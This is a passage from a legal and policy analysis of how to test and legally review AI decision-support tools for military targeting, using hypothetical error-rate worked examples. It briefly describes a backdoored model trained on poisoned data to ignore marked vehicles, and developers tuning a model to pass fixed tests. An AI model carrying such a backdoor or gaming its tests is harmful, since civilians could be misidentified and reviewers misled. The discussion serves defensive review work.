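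Testers have no set of correct answers for how a commander should weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Two reasonable commanders may disagree about whether three expected civilian deaths are excessive for an attack on a particular command post, and no treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given advantage justifies. A tester who marked their decisions right or wrong would have to invent that standard. The tester can, however, establish whether the commander received the estimate of civilian harm before deciding, knew how uncertain it was, and had time to question it.

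Drinkall also measured the models' tolerance of civilian harm by the simulated casualties of the strikes they chose. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This trend is worrying in a tool that might advise commanders during a long crisis, but it does not show that the later strikes were disproportionate, because the figure leaves out their military advantage.

### The same tool with careful and hurried checkers

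A larger version of the earlier comparison between two units, using hypothetical figures, shows how much a test can miss if it leaves out the people. A tool examines 1,000 candidates, of whom 100 are lawful targets. It flags 90 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900, so a third of its 135 flags are wrong.

Two groups of analysts check the flags. The careful group rejects 80 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the right ones. The hurried group rejects 20 per cent of the wrong flags and 1 per cent of the right ones. The results below are averages, so some are fractions.

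| | Careful checkers | Hurried checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected, out of 45 | 36 | 9 |
| Wrong flags approved | 9 | 36 |
| Right flags approved, out of 90 | 85.5 | 89.1 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 9.5% | 29% |

The software is the same in both columns. Hurried checking exposes 27 more people to a mistaken attack but lets the force keep fewer than four additional lawful targets.

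A rejection rate of 20 per cent is plausible. Bo quotes an intelligence source who told the Israeli magazine +972 that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, only to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputes press accounts of how it uses the system. If nine of the 45 wrongly flagged people were women, staff who checked only for sex would reject those nine and approve the other 36.

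The choice of measure matters even before anyone checks the flags. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines the accuracy of an AI system as the percentage of its predictions or classifications that are correct. The tool in the example correctly classifies 90 targets and 855 other people, so it is 94.5 per cent accurate. A program that never flagged anyone would still be 90 per cent accurate. The manual also calls for precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of real targets that the tool finds. In the example, precision is 67 per cent and recall is 90 per cent. For distinction, precision is much more informative than accuracy, because an attack can follow only from a flag.

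Precision also depends on the proportion of lawful targets in the sample. If only 20 of the 1,000 candidates were lawful targets, the same tool would flag 18 of them and 49 other people. Even with the careful checkers, about 36 per cent of the approvals would be wrong. The software and the analysts would be performing as well as before, but there would be fewer lawful targets to find. Bo makes the more general point that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and does not necessarily indicate how a model will perform in new circumstances. A reviewer should therefore ask what proportion of the test cases were lawful targets and whether the cases resembled conditions where the force will use the tool.

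### How many trials a low error rate needs

Suppose a reviewer wants evidence that a tool wrongly nominates fewer than 1 in 100 ambulances. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the probability of completing n independent trials without an error would be 0.99 to the power of n. For 100 trials that is about 37 per cent, so 100 trials without an error would be weak evidence. The probability falls to about 5 per cent at 299 trials, so roughly 300 ambulances without a wrong nomination would support a rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the tool made one error, the reviewer would need about 473 trials to support the same claim. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 trials without an error.

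The reviewer needs these numbers for every category and setting that matters. Six protected categories in four settings would require 7,200 trials. Software can process those cases quickly, but analysts spending half an hour on each would need 3,600 hours, or 60 days for a unit of five working 12-hour shifts.

The trials must also be independent, which makes testing harder still. Three hundred pictures of the same ambulance are not 300 independent trials, and neither are 300 decisions by one analyst, who may make the same mistake every time. A test with users therefore needs many different people as well as many cases.

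A sensible compromise is to run the software alone on the full set and give analysts a smaller set that contains plenty of the software's mistakes. If analysts rejected 80 per cent of 300 independent wrong flags, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. The tester could then combine the two results, as in the table above. The calculation is valid only if analysts would reject the same share of wrong flags in real work as in the trial, and they may not, for example because of automation bias or fatigue.

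A 1 per cent error rate is also less safe than it sounds. If the example's tool flagged only 1 per cent of the 900 people who were not targets, it would still produce nine wrong flags alongside 90 right ones, so 1 flag in 11 would be wrong. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. Even if only 1 per cent of those nominations were wrong, there would be about ten mistaken targets on the first day.

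### What US test guidance requires

On paper, the US Department of Defense already expects testers to include the users. Its December 2024 manual governs operational testing, in which testers evaluate a system in realistic conditions. They must evaluate the AI model together with the rest of the system and the "human-machine team". The matters they have to examine include:

- how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle
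- how far users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves the range of conditions in which it is expected to perform well
- whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome
- whether users have adequate instructions and resources.

The third item resembles the test for precautions described above. The manual also requires a set of test data that the developers never see. This set must represent operations realistically, contain examples unlike the training data, and allow for false or erroneous inputs. Without it, a developer could tune a model to the test, and the reviewer would learn little from the results about how the model handles new cases.

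The manual sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials. Test organisations must define for themselves what makes a test adequate. The manual's main criteria are whether a system is effective, suitable, survivable and, where relevant, lethal, not whether it is lawful. A targeting tool could be effective overall and still nominate too many ambulance crews as targets, so the legal reviewer would have to request separate figures for protected categories before the trial begins. Repeating an exercise with dozens of analysts to collect those figures later would be expensive.

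The Department of Defense gives similar guidance for earlier stages. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for tests of how people and machines work as a team and of "calibrated trust", meaning that users rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. But the department's guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) states that measures of teamwork between people and such systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues find in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* (2025) that certification procedures designed for conventional systems offer little clarity on measures or standards for AI.

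The 2024 manual has a more immediate limitation: it excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, until test procedures for it mature. As issued, the department's most detailed rules on testing AI with its users therefore did not apply to Claude, the generative model that helped produce the first day's targets in Iran. The military may have tested this use of Claude under other procedures.

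### Testing under pressure to deploy

US policy has since put more emphasis on speed. A January 2026 strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. It also directs officials to give the forces the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. In the memo, the department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks.

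The memo does not mention legal reviews, and the board cannot waive tests that Congress has required. But the board could still affect a review indirectly by waiving a user trial that a lawyer would have relied on to approve a tool. Thirty days is also too short for the 7,200-case test, which would take the hypothetical unit of five analysts twice that long. By then the supplier might have released another model.

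There is a real argument for speed, because older procedures assumed that a system would stay fixed after its test, and a lengthy trial of a model that the supplier is about to replace may be wasted. Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of old barriers necessary and overdue, but they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 it increased the number of AI suppliers authorised on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in test infrastructure, staff or legal capacity. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, including reliability and compliance with the law, one of its four pillars, but did not assign the work to an office or direct any money to it. Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed evaluation can be self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped,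 and then stop using it.

In March 2026, the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the department planned to revise its weapon test policies again by the end of the year. The GAO had recommended an iterative approach that uses digital models of the system under test. This approach could make it cheaper to repeat software tests after each update, but simulations of equipment will not show how analysts behave when they are tired.

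### The absence of a legal error limit

Even a perfect trial could not settle whether a system's error rate is lawful, because neither Article 36 nor the rules on attacks set an acceptable rate. Bo finds no agreement among states or developers on how accurate an autonomous weapon must be, and asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make one inherently indiscriminate. The same uncertainty applies to a tool that only advises.

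Human performance is hard to use as a benchmark instead, because militaries keep much of the relevant information secret and, as Bo points out, statistics on human errors in targeting are lacking. She also cites medical research in which people tolerated fewer errors from AI than from humans, so a limit based on public expectations might differ from one based on past practice.

Testers can partly solve the problem of the missing benchmark by giving the same files to two similar groups of analysts, only one of which has the tool, and comparing their wrong approvals. The group without the tool provides the human error rate missing from the archives. Testers should report the number of wrong approvals per day as well as the percentage, because a faster group can have a lower error rate and still endanger more civilians. But improving on past practice would not be enough to make a tool lawful,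 because that practice may have been poor.

A reviewer can also use test results without a fixed limit, as reviewers already do with missile accuracy. In the worked example, the faster procedure's 29 per cent is very hard to defend if careful checking, which gave 9.5 per cent, was feasible. The legal argument depends on the difference between the two procedures, so the reviewer need not decide whether 9.5 per cent is acceptable. A ministry could reply that careful checks would take too long in a war. The trial could not settle that dispute, but it would at least show how many more people the faster procedure wrongly approves for attack, which is 27 in the example.

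This reasoning is weaker when there is only one procedure to test and no obvious way to improve it. The reviewer must then judge an absolute number, and two competent reviewers could disagree. A ministry can set its own limit as policy, provided it does not present it as a requirement of international law.

### Errors with more than one cause

Bo raises a different difficulty in reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that autonomous weapons could identify targets more accurately than soldiers. She thinks comparing the two is misleading, because people and machines increasingly make targeting decisions together and their errors are hard to separate. Programmers and data labellers build their assumptions into a model, the model influences the analyst, and a mistake at one stage can cause another. Bo cites the term "forced error" for cases in which a person makes the final mistake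 but earlier features of the system made it inevitable.

A test of the whole process can count mistaken approvals at the end without separating the entangled human and machine errors that contributed to them. Bo recommends examining the errors that people and machines produce together rather than those of isolated components. Her argument therefore supports including people in the test and counts against a review that relies on the software's accuracy alone.

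Her point does matter when someone has to fix the process. A tester can learn something by changing one feature at a time. Suppose analysts receive 100 wrong nominations under each of four arrangements, using either a screen that shows the software's summary first or one that shows the underlying evidence first:

| | Little time per file | Ample time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Summary first | 80 wrongly approved | 65 wrongly approved |
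| Evidence first | 70 wrongly approved | 30 wrongly approved |

Starting from the worst arrangement, a better screen alone prevents 10 wrong approvals and more time alone prevents 15. Together they prevent 50, twice the sum of the separate effects. Because each change works much better when the other is present, a reviewer cannot sensibly divide all 50 between "machine error" and "human error". The reviewer can still see the need to require both the better screen and enough time to use it.

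A court could not tell from the trial whom to blame for a particular strike. Bo is mainly concerned with criminal responsibility, which depends on what individuals knew and intended as well as on how a process performed on average. The test record could also become evidence in a criminal case, since a commander who had read that 80 out of 100 wrong nominations got through would find it hard to claim surprise.

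### Numbers and the judgement of proportionality

Jessica Dorsey, who developed the three-layer framework with Assaad, argued in 2026 that decision-support tools extend a long military habit of translating legal judgements into numbers. She regards proportionality as a qualitative judgement that depends on context, and fears that commanders will give too much weight to what the software can count. They may then leave out harm that is hard to count, such as psychological injury or the loss of a livelihood.

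One of Dorsey's examples is the casualty cut-off value. The US military used to set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a higher level. Dorsey argues that although this number was never meant to define what the law allowed, it could act as an anchor, so that commanders came to see any figure below it as acceptable. Test results might have the same effect. A commander who hears that a tool's estimates are "90 per cent accurate" could treat an estimate of four civilian deaths as settled and spend less time looking for ways to avoid those deaths.

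Bo makes a related objection to treating any accuracy score as a measure of legal compliance. Distinction and proportionality both require someone to evaluate the situation as a whole, not just recognise and classify objects. A tool might correctly identify a man with a rifle without establishing whether he is a fighter, a guard or a farmer.

These are good reasons not to score the weighing, or to let software recommend whether expected harm is excessive. They are much weaker reasons not to test the estimates that commanders already receive. A commander who believes six people are in a building when there are 12 will make a poor judgement, however carefully he or she reasons. Dorsey also wants armed forces to compare the harm they expected before a strike with the harm they find afterwards, which would test the estimates on real attacks, and to use the results in later decisions.

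Commanders may still anchor on an estimate even if the tester measures only facts, because they are likely to give a tested number more weight than an untested one. To check for this, testers could give one group of commanders a single estimate and another group a range with a list of what the tool does not count, then give both groups a late report of more civilians. If the first group is slower to reconsider, the reviewer has grounds to require the second display. The test would measure whether commanders remained open to new information, without judging their final decisions right or wrong.

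## Data provenance, operating conditions and repeat reviews

A test result applies to one version of a tool, and to places and people similar to those in the test. If the supplier retrains the model or the force uses the tool in another region, the result may no longer apply. A reviewer therefore has to decide how much to find out about the data behind a tool, and how long an approval should last.

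The data that a legal review has to examine depends partly on the review's scope. A review of weapons alone does not cover the data behind advisory software. A review of the software has to examine its training data. A review of people and software together also has to examine the information that analysts receive each day and whether they could tell if that information was wrong.

### How flawed data can lead to unlawful attacks

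SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes two ways skewed data can cause harm. A tool may misidentify civilians or their property as lawful targets, which threatens compliance with the principle of distinction and the duty to verify targets. It may also fail to detect civilians near a target, so the commander underestimates the harm an attack will cause. This threatens compliance with the principle of proportionality and the duty to minimise civilian harm.

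Misidentification often starts with a proxy, an indirect sign that developers use because they cannot directly measure whether someone is a fighter. Prepaid phone cards and groups of men carrying weapons can be misleading proxies for an armed group. SIPRI points out that in some communities many civilians use prepaid phones, and that men carry weapons to hunt or to celebrate. A model trained on data from places where neither habit is common could nominate wedding guests as targets.

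Using proxies can also cause a tool to miss civilians. SIPRI gives the example of a tool that uses phone activity to judge whether civilians are present and so overlooks people with little access to phones. Suppose a block of flats has 75 residents and 60 active phones, and developers build a tool that assumes 0.8 phones per resident. If a power cut later leaves only 15 phones on, the tool will estimate about 19 residents, although all 75 are still there.

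In what SIPRI calls "data drift", conditions change during a war until the training data no longer match them. For instance, the proportion of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent in a conflict, so a dataset that represented the population well before the war may represent it badly two years later.

A wrong output does not automatically make an attack unlawful. According to SIPRI, much depends on whether the force could or should have foreseen the error. A negligent failure to take reasonable steps may breach the duty of precautions even if nobody intended the harm. In the phone example, a force that knew about both the power cut and the tool's reliance on phones would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the error. But an analyst who did not know that the tool counted phones would have had no reason to expect the power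 cut to affect its output.

SIPRI drew on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where experts discussed hypothetical cases. Its report is good evidence of how these errors could arise, but does not measure how often they do. SIPRI says only that the duty of precautions "arguably" extends to the choice of training data.

### What a provenance record should contain

Data provenance is the record of where a tool's training and input data came from, how people labelled them and how old they are. Article 36 does not prescribe such a record. A reviewer could work from one with seven entries, each of which helps to answer a legal question:

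| Entry | What the supplier or force records | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who collected the data, how and with what permission | Did the collection respect privacy and other human rights? Is the source reliable enough to help verify a target? |
| Date | When they collected each part and last updated it | Do the data still help to distinguish fighters from civilians, given how people now live and move? |
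| Place | Which regions and types of terrain the data cover | Do the data match the normal or expected use? |
| Labelling rules | Who labelled the data, what instructions they had and how they handled doubt | Did they apply the legal definition of a target and presume civilian status in cases of doubt? |
| Gaps | Which people, buildings and conditions are rare or missing | Could the tool overlook civilians whom a proportionality assessment has to count? |
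| Synthetic data | What proportion is artificial, and which real examples the developers compared it with | Is there real evidence that the tool recognises protected people? |
| Live feeds | Which sensors and databases supply the tool in use, and with what delay | Would news that a target has become civilian arrive in time to cancel an attack? |

Labelling rules deserve particular attention because testing may not expose a bad one. For example, three people might label the armed man in each of 1,000 video clips as a fighter or a civilian, with the majority deciding. If two labellers see a fighter and one sees a civilian in 300 clips, the developer records all 300 men as fighters, although the law would treat many of those cases as doubtful. If testers use the same rule to label the test data, a model that repeats the mistake every time will get a perfect score. The reviewer would have to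 read the labelling instructions to discover the problem.

Synthetic data can give a similar false assurance. SIPRI notes that datasets often contain few examples of people surrendering, because surrender may be rare in a conflict. A developer could fill the gap with 10,000 computer-generated images of men with both arms raised. But SIPRI's workshop participants stressed that gestures of surrender are likely to differ between cultures, and the extra images would provide no evidence about any gesture other than raised arms.

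The list of live feeds should include the users if the tool learns from their decisions. SIPRI warns that a system with such a feedback loop may adopt one user's preferences. If an analyst approves too many young men as targets and the tool treats each approval as a correct answer, the tool will nominate more young men.

A record of who has had access to the data also helps guard against deliberate tampering. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) describes a model that misclassifies targets in ways normal tests would not reveal because it was trained on a manipulated dataset. An enemy might, for example, plant images that teach a model to ignore any vehicle with a certain mark. Testers who did not know about the mark would be unlikely to include it in their tests.

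People disagree about how much a state can realistically learn about a system's training data. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to this data. But many military tools now rely on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that private companies train without a particular military use in mind. Some technical experts also doubt that anyone can audit machine-learning systems well enough, even with access to the data.

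The developer probably cannot provide a complete record of a foundation model's training data, but can document the data used to adapt the model to targeting. These data are much smaller in volume and more likely to contain the labels and proxies that matter legally. For the rest of the training data, the reviewer has to rely more on tests with local data that the supplier has never seen. These tests provide weaker assurance than a record would, so the reviewer should set narrower limits on use.

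Collecting more local data can itself create a legal problem, because a force may have to watch a city's residents to represent its minorities, dialects and family structures. SIPRI reports that some experts see surveillance as the downside of contextual data. A reviewer who asks for a more representative dataset should also ask how the force will collect it.

### Who holds the information

The state has the duty to review, but companies hold much of the information it needs. Goussac and Liivoja reported contractual and proprietary barriers in 2025, and they now add classification, fear of liability and a shortage of technical expertise among reviewers.

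In 2016, legal reviewers at the UK Ministry of Defence required all relevant documents as soon as they were available, including live firing results and computer modelling, and listed them in footnotes to the legal advice. A reviewer of a targeting tool could list the model version and dataset in the same way. Anyone could then use the footnote to check whether the approval still matched the software in use.

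An internal rule of this kind does not bind a supplier unless it is also in the contract. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that contracts should require suppliers to share the documents needed for a robust legal review and should provide for repeated assessment as the product changes. They also want states to publish their expectations for error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols. Ministries should set these requirements before they invite bids, because safeguards are difficult to add to a finished product.

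Goussac and Boulanin do not draft the clauses. A reviewer of a targeting tool would need terms along these lines:

- The supplier delivers the provenance record before the ministry accepts the tool, and updates it with every release.
- Reviewers and security-cleared testers can inspect the training and test data, at the supplier's premises if the supplier will not release copies.
- The supplier hands over all test results, including failures, with separate figures for each setting and protected category.
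- The ministry can run its own tests or appoint an independent tester, using data the supplier has not seen.
- No update reaches users until the ministry accepts it, and the previous version remains available.
- The supplier gives notice of any change to the model, data, thresholds or feeds, and explains its expected effect.
- The tool keeps logs of its nominations, and the supplier reports serious faults that it discovers through other customers.
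- The supplier must correct a fault that makes lawful use doubtful, and the ministry can suspend use without penalty.
- The same duties bind subcontractors, including the company that provides any foundation model.

The term on updates matters most for "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps improving the model, usually through the cloud. Without that term, analysts could finish a shift using the version the lawyer approved and return the next morning to a different version with the same interface.

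Some of these terms have precedents. Goussac and Boulanin report that a 2022 US Department of Defense plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies for systems that the department cannot use in line with its ethical principles. In November 2025 the UK started a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models against the ministry's own benchmarks. Independent testing is essential because, if a contractual promise of 99 per cent accuracy proves false, the ministry can claim against the supplier, but that does not help the people the tool misidentified.

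Smaller buyers may not have enough leverage to obtain all this. Ukraine's Brave1 marketplace lets military units choose directly from more than 1,000 products, and a unit that needs drones this week will not negotiate over training data. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review before being listed, although Goussac and Boulanin found few details about the review. The marketplace could make a provenance record a condition of listing, so that one negotiation would cover every unit that bought the product.

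### From test coverage to operating limits

The reviewer can derive limits on use by comparing the places where the force plans to use a tool with the places where testers have tried it. Take a hypothetical tool that watches roads from a drone and flags vehicles that may be carrying military supplies. It looks for vehicles that stop briefly at several buildings, often in the same order. Testers run it on civilian journeys in a farming district and a nearby town:

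| Setting | Civilian journeys tested | Wrong flags | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming district, day | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | Approve |
| Farming district, night | 1,000 | 15 (1.5%) | Approve if a second source confirms each flag |
| Small town, day | 100 | 0 | Wait for more tests |
| City | 0 | No data | Do not approve |

The town has the best score, but 100 journeys without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3 per cent. The reviewer has more reason to trust the daytime result from the farming district, even though it includes five errors.

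The front line then moves and commanders want to use the tool in a city. Delivery vans, taxis and rubbish lorries all stop briefly at several buildings, so a pattern that was unusual in the countryside is normal there. The farming district had 500 civilian journeys a day, and the tool wrongly flagged an average of 1 per cent of them, or about five a day. In a city with 50,000 journeys a day, the same rate would produce 500 wrong flags. If the delivery rounds raised the rate to 4 per cent, there would be 2,000, far too many for analysts who could investigate only five a day.

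A condition that says "use with caution in urban areas" would be little help to them. They need a limit, a sign that they are about to exceed it and an instruction about what to do:

| Limit | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Use only in the districts on the test map | A flagged vehicle is outside the map, or the unit receives orders to move | The software blocks the flag, and the unit asks for a review before using the tool in the new area |
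| Use only in traffic similar to that in the tests | The tool flags more than 20 of every 1,000 vehicles in a day, compared with about 12 in the tests | The unit stops acting on flags until testers find the cause |
| Use only while the test data reflect normal life in the district | Many people flee or arrive, fuel runs out, or six months pass | Testers repeat the trial with recent footage |

The test figure of 12 flags per 1,000 vehicles assumes ten wrong flags and two right ones. In the city the tool would flag at least 40 per 1,000, so the warning would appear on the first day. The flag count is a more dependable sign than the share of flags that analysts reject, because the software can count its own flags, while hurried analysts may reject almost none. The count would not reveal vehicles that the tool fails to detect, so someone would also have to watch a sample of the raw footage.

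A refusal to approve the tool for the city need not be permanent. Testers could run it on city footage without showing its flags to the targeting staff, and compare the flags with what analysts learn from other sources. After a few thousand journeys, the reviewer would have results for the city to add to the table. The main drawback is the delay, which commanders may resent if they have no other way to watch so many roads.

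Most of the experts SIPRI consulted thought that forces should not use AI-enabled autonomous weapons in populated areas, because changing environments are harder to represent in a dataset. For decision support, SIPRI puts more emphasis on users checking outputs against other sources. The experts' reasoning still applies to advisory tools, particularly those that classify targets by behaviour. For example, a van that makes six stops could be supplying soldiers or delivering bread, whereas a tank is a military object wherever it is.

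### When an approval stops being valid

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, means and methods without defining "new". A change to an approved tool may make it new again, but states and scholars disagree about how large the change must be.

In its 2016 account, the UK promises a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. This is broader than Buchan's test of a material change, although he cites the British sentence in support of his test. If the lighter drone in his example could fly further, its capability would have changed, and the British wording would seem to require a review that he considers unnecessary.

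Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), monitoring is the third stage Copeland proposes, after reviewers tell designers about the law and then decide whether the system is lawful. Monitoring can be combined with a threshold for a new decision, so it does not require a full review every day. The Australian Department of Defence's 2020 instruction, for example, required reviews of "materially modified" weapons.

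None of these sources discusses in detail the changes most likely to affect a targeting tool. The table applies their wording to four of these changes and extends the Australian approach from autonomous weapons to decision support.

| Change | Buchan | United Kingdom (2016) | Australia and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Review if the update materially changes how the tool selects targets | Review if the update changes what the tool can do | Test each update and reassess legality if the results differ |
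| Engineers add phone locations to a tool that used only video | Probably review, because the tool now selects people on a new basis | Review, because the tool has a new capability | Reassess the tool, including its effect on privacy |
| A unit lowers the confidence threshold | Review if the change materially affects who becomes a target | Review, because the tool now nominates weaker candidates | Reassess the errors and the human checks |
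| Headquarters cuts the time for checking | Review if the cut becomes standing practice and materially changes the method of warfare | Probably review, as a change in use | Reassess whether human control is still adequate |

The confidence threshold is the score a candidate must reach before the software nominates it. A user may be able to change it with a slider, without touching the code. Suppose a tool with a threshold of 90 makes 100 nominations a day, 10 of them wrong, and at 80 it makes 180, 45 of them wrong. If the analysts have 2,000 minutes a day for checking, lowering the threshold also cuts their time per nomination from 20 minutes to about 11. A reviewer who treated the slider as a minor setting would miss both the additional errors and the shorter checking time.

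Buchan's test requires the least work and suits changes whose effects are obvious in advance, but model updates are harder to judge. An engineer who retrains a model to recognise a new type of lorry may not know whether the model has become worse at recognising ambulances until someone tests it. The force therefore has to examine every update to find out which are material, and that examination is much of what supporters of life-cycle review want.

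The British wording would catch more changes, but it could overwhelm the reviewers. Goussac and Boulanin report that since 2024 the ministry's default in procurement has been to field a basic version quickly and improve it in use. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. A full legal review of each improvement would be slow, and lawyers who had to sign dozens of reviews might stop reading carefully.

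It is probably best to give every change a short check and fully review those that affect a legal function. The reviewer can set the rules for the short check in the original approval. For example, a model update could go ahead without a lawyer if it made no more wrong nominations than the approved version on a fixed set of test cases, with separate totals for protected categories. Any new data source, target type or area of use, or any reduction in human checks, would go back to the reviewer.

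Testers must compare each update with the version that the lawyer approved. If each monthly update raises the error rate by half a percentage point, engineers who compare it only with the previous month's version may call every change minor, even though a tool that started with a 5 per cent error rate would reach 11 per cent after a year. Testers should also replace some of the test cases from time to time, or developers will gradually tune the model to pass them.

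Data drift is a problem for any rule that requires a new review only when the tool changes. In the block of flats example, the estimates became dangerously low when the power failed, although nobody had altered the software, the threshold or the procedure. Buchan's test would not obviously require a new review, and neither would the British test unless someone counted the blackout as a change in use. Monitoring could catch the problem if somebody compared the estimates with other evidence.

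Goussac and Liivoja find a legal basis for acting in such cases in the general duty to respect the laws of war and ensure respect for them, set out in Article 1 common to the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Unlike Article 36, this duty is not limited to "new" capabilities or to the period before use, so they consider it a more natural basis for reviewing tools whose effects may change in service. Their argument is persuasive when a state learns that its tool has become unreliable, because the state cannot then reasonably rely on an old approval. But Article 1 does not set a timetable or specify how closely a state must look for problems it does not yet know about.

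Buchan would also require another review when a state takes on new legal obligations, for example by joining a treaty, even if the tool has not changed. Some states already consider likely legal developments during a review. He attributes this to cost, since few states would want to develop a capability that a treaty may soon prohibit.

### What reviews of cyber tools suggest about timing

States have faced a version of this problem with software for attacking computer networks. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano draw lessons from it in a December 2025 post, *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*. Developers usually build a cyber tool for a specific operation or target and may have to modify it often, because the target's defences change. States may therefore have to repeat reviews even during hostilities.

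Vestner and Borgesano suggest borrowing a distinction from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A tool would need a new review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that do not alter its operational effects. They concede that the boundary is difficult to define in practice. For a targeting tool, those effects would include who becomes a target, how many civilians the commander expects to harm, and whether the software still runs properly.

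They also recommend reviewing an outside product while the state is still considering the offer, when it has the most leverage over the supplier. For reviews during operations, they point to Germany, which reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning and combines the review with the duty to take precautions. This lets the reviewer consider the actual target and the current version of the tool.

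The comparison is limited because a cyber tool built to disable one radar station may be used only once, while a targeting tool may inform thousands of decisions over several months. A review tied to one operation can cover most of what matters for the cyber tool, but a lawyer who reviews one planned strike will probably miss a targeting error that occurs once in every 50 nominations. The German approach is therefore better suited to checking a change before an operation than to approving the underlying model.

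A scenario from a May 2025 symposium shows how the two kinds of review could work together. In the Lieber Institute post on reviews at the tactical edge, two US Army lawyers describe an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous targeting system no longer recognises them. The force needs a software update, possibly within hours. Under Army policy, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion becomes invalid and a central office must review the weapon again. The lawyers ask at what point retraining a system to counter a new enemy tactic should require this new review.

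The same trick would defeat an advisory tool that looks for tanks in drone footage. Engineers could retrain it overnight with pictures of tyre-covered tanks, but it might then start to flag lorries carrying tyres to a garage. A headquarters that had approved the base model could have given the unit a standard set of images of civilian vehicles for testing every update. The unit would discover the mistake in minutes if the set included lorries loaded with tyres. Otherwise, the update could pass the test and still be dangerous, so someone would have to think to add those lorries before the tool went back into use.

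## Users, their training and the time they have

Test images can show whether an updated model wrongly flags lorries carrying tyres, but not whether an analyst will reject the flag. A lawyer who reviews only weapons leaves the analyst's response to commanders. A lawyer who reviews only the software can require a human check without finding out how well people perform it. If the review covers people and software together, the lawyer has to ask whether the check works and whether training can make it reliable.

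Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, warned a United Nations meeting of "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform legal and safety functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so (Bode, 2026). Training might improve an analyst's mental capacity, but it doesn't provide more time or information.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by approving an attack on a bus that the software marked as a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software gave no alert, such as a family in a house that the screen shows as empty. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting advice they have good reason to trust. Training that teaches only suspicion could reduce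 automation bias but make algorithm aversion worse.

More accurate software can make people worse at catching its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. For example, a tool might make 10 mistakes in 100 nominations, of which analysts catch eight. An improved version might make only two, but analysts who have grown used to its being right might catch just one. The new version is still safer, because one mistake gets through instead of two. But a reviewer who assumed that analysts would still catch 80 per cent would expect only 0.4 mistakes to get through, less than half the actual number.

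The interface and the available time also affect how people use advice. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel at which Klonowska said that whether a user has one, three or five hours for a decision significantly changes how they can work with a tool. Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO suggested showing the advantages and disadvantages of several options instead of a single recommendation. He also warned that users may not have time to consider a long explanation.

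### What the Vincennes crew could see

Researchers draw different lessons from the 1988 Vincennes disaster, in which the ship's display showed the airliner's altitude but not how fast it was changing. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead uses it as one of four cases linking military accidents to how armed forces develop software.

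The remedy would be training in when to trust the equipment if the crew distrusted a correct output, or a better display if the display was at fault. The display more convincingly explains the altitude error, since the crew could not have rejected a rate of climb that the screen never showed. Distrust or stress better explains why they also misreported the aircraft's civilian signal. A reviewer could separate the two causes by giving similar crews the same exercise with different displays.

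Ding also discusses the 2017 collision between the USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but investigators later found problems with the navigation software. In its own review, the Navy observed that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators who trained on older systems. A user's certificate should therefore name the version of the interface the user trained on.

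### Experiments with civilians and cadets

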